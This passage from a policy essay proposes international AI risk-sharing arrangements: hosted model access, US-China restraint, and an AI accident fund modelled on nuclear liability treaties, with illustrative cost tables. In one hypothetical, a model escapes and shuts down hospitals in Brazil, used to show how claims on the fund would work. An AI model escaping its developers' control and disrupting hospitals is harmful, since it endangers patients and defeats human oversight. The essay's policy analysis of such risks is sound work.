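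This reply works better for hosted models than for chips, which a supplier can't take back. It also creates a political problem, because the control that makes hosted access safer also lets the supplier switch it off. America's allies discovered this in June 2026, when they lost access to Anthropic's newest models. Countries would have more reason to accept hosted access if the agreement listed the grounds for withdrawal and required advance notice except in an emergency.

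Controlling access is also a poor way to restrain the two leading powers, since both build their own models. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to Hatz, scholars think the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve America's nuclear lead. Beijing could see an American-led system for rationing chips in the same way. Many poorer countries might also object if a few suppliers decided who deserved the technology. The bargain would be fairer if these countries helped write the conditions and the suppliers had to meet them too.

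### How nuclear accidents are paid for

Nuclear power has the best-developed system for sharing the losses from a dangerous technology. WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) dates the Paris and Vienna conventions to the 1960s. Under the Vienna Convention, which had 48 parties in January 2026, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly and exclusively liable, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). This means that victims do not have to prove the operator was careless, and that they claim only from the operator, even if another company supplied a faulty valve.

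A serious accident could cost more than an operator or its insurer can pay, so some countries have promised to add public money. Under a protocol reproduced by the University of Oregon, members of one European scheme raised the amount they provide to up to €1.5 billion per accident, including at least €700 million from insurance or similar funds.

The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) is open to countries around the world and provides compensation in two layers. The country where the nuclear plant stands must first make available 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $400 million. If the damage exceeds that amount, all the member countries contribute to a common pool.

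The treaty calculates each country's contribution in two parts:

1. The country pays 300 SDRs for each megawatt of its reactors' thermal power.
2. The treaty adds up those payments for all members and takes 10% of the total as a second sum. Members divide this sum in proportion to the rates at which they pay for the UN's budget.

Countries with reactors provide more than 90% of the treaty's compensation pool. Except for the country where the accident happened, no country's share of the total can exceed its UN assessment rate plus eight percentage points, although this limit rises once countries with enough reactor capacity have joined. Half the pool is available for damage anywhere the treaty covers, and the other half is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

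The United States belongs to the convention, but China attended the 2025 meeting only as an observer. The IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) counted 11 member countries, which together had about 43% of the world's operating reactors. Britain joined on 1 January 2026, according to the UK government (2026).

Countries without reactors have been slow to join the nuclear compensation convention. The Ghana Embassy in Vienna says that only three African states belong, partly because others worry about having to pay. In January 2026 the members adopted a change that would exempt every country without a reactor from paying. The FCDO's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) shows that all members must ratify the change before it takes effect. An AI fund could avoid this problem by exempting countries from the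 start if they have no large data centres.

### An illustrative fund for AI accidents

An AI fund could use the original formula, with computing power in place of reactor capacity. Suppose every UN member joined, and governments set the charge on computing power high enough to raise $1 billion after a major accident. The table uses the UN panel's estimates of where the largest AI supercomputers are, and UN budget rates of about 22% for the United States and 20% for China. It leaves out exemptions for simplicity.

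| | Share of computing power | Charge for computing power | Charge by UN rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | $750 million | $22 million | $772 million |
| China | 15% | $150 million | $20 million | $170 million |
| All other countries | 10% | $100 million | $58 million | $158 million |
| World | 100% | $1,000 million | $100 million | $1,100 million |

If the accident began in the United States, no cap would apply to the American payment, and the fund would collect the full $1.1 billion. If it began in China, the United States would pay at most 30% of that total, or $330 million, and the fund would collect only $658 million. Governments would probably need a higher cap for AI than for nuclear power, because one country has so much of the computing power.

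If an American company's model escaped and shut down hospitals in Brazil, the United States would first have to provide its national layer of compensation. If that was not enough, the hospitals could claim from the pool, including the $550 million reserved for victims abroad. The nuclear convention also covers the cost of reasonable measures to prevent damage when an incident creates a grave and imminent threat. Under a similar rule, the AI fund could repay hospitals in Chile for the cost of disconnecting their computers before the model reached them.

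The comparison with nuclear reactors is imperfect in several ways. Inspectors can trace radiation to a reactor, but victims of an AI attack might struggle to prove which model caused the harm. A reactor also stays in one country, whereas an American developer may train a model in Malaysia and sell it in France. Governments would have to decide whether to charge the country where the chips are or the country where their owner is based. If a criminal alters a model that anyone can download, it's not obvious who the operator is.

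The fund would also help inspectors check whether countries were showing restraint. Members of the nuclear convention must list their reactors, and other members can challenge the list. A similar register of data centres would give inspectors a starting point. However, countries would have a financial reason to under-report their chips, so inspectors could not rely on the register alone.

### Damage that nobody could pay for

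Liability can discourage accidents as well as compensate victims. In the simple model of restraint, a power that cheats counts its own expected loss of 4 but not its rival's equal loss. If it also had to compensate the rival, it would count a loss of 8. A detection chance of about 17% would then be enough to deter cheating, instead of 50%.

This works only if the country or company responsible can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It might therefore accept a risk that would be terrible for everyone else. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion, and the illustrative fund would pay about one ten-thousandth of it.

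Liability is useful for accidents that societies can survive. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no company to sue, no court to hear the case, no government to contribute and nobody left to compensate. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so it would pay no more for causing extinction than for an accident that bankrupted it. Governments therefore have to prevent the worst accidents through warnings and restraint.

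### Where each arrangement could be based

The four kinds of risk-sharing need different members, so they would not all fit in one organisation.

| | G7 | G20 | OECD | UN | Direct US-China arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Fast exchanges among allies | A common deadline for reports | The shared format for incidents | A list of contacts in every country | Needed for urgent alerts between the two |
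| Restraint | Unsuitable, because China is absent | A place for leaders to bargain and endorse a deal | Technical definitions, if China accepts them | A way to extend a deal to other countries | Essential |
| Access | Trusted access to models for allies | Minimum conditions that suppliers agree on | Reviews of whether countries meet the conditions | Computing time and training for poorer countries | Not needed to begin, but useful to stop one supplier from undercutting the other |
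| Losses | A small trial fund | A bargain on how much the largest countries pay | Detailed rules and administration | A treaty open to everyone | Not needed to begin, but the fund would be small without both |

Restraint has to start with the United States and China because each would want to check the other for itself. An outside body could hold the documents or supply neutral experts, but neither government is likely to let a vote among other countries decide whether its rival is cheating. The two governments could negotiate privately and announce the result at the G20, where their leaders already meet. The UN could then invite other countries to join, and the Security Council could bind those that refused if no permanent member vetoed the move.

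Governments also need a direct line for urgent warnings, since two that suspect each other of an attack can't wait for a committee to meet. Routine reports can go through existing bodies, and the UN could keep the list of contacts.

Other countries could start sharing access and losses without a US-China agreement. The G7 could test hosted access among its members, and the UN could offer computing time to countries that the G7 leaves out. But if Chinese suppliers offered similar models without conditions, few countries would accept strict conditions from American suppliers.

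A compensation fund could be based at the OECD or the UN. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency already looks after the Paris Convention, and the IAEA, part of the UN system, acts as secretariat for meetings on supplementary compensation. The UN would suit a worldwide fund better because China is a member of the UN but not of the OECD. At the same rates, the illustrative fund would collect $275 million after an accident if the United States stayed out, and $110 million if China also stayed out.
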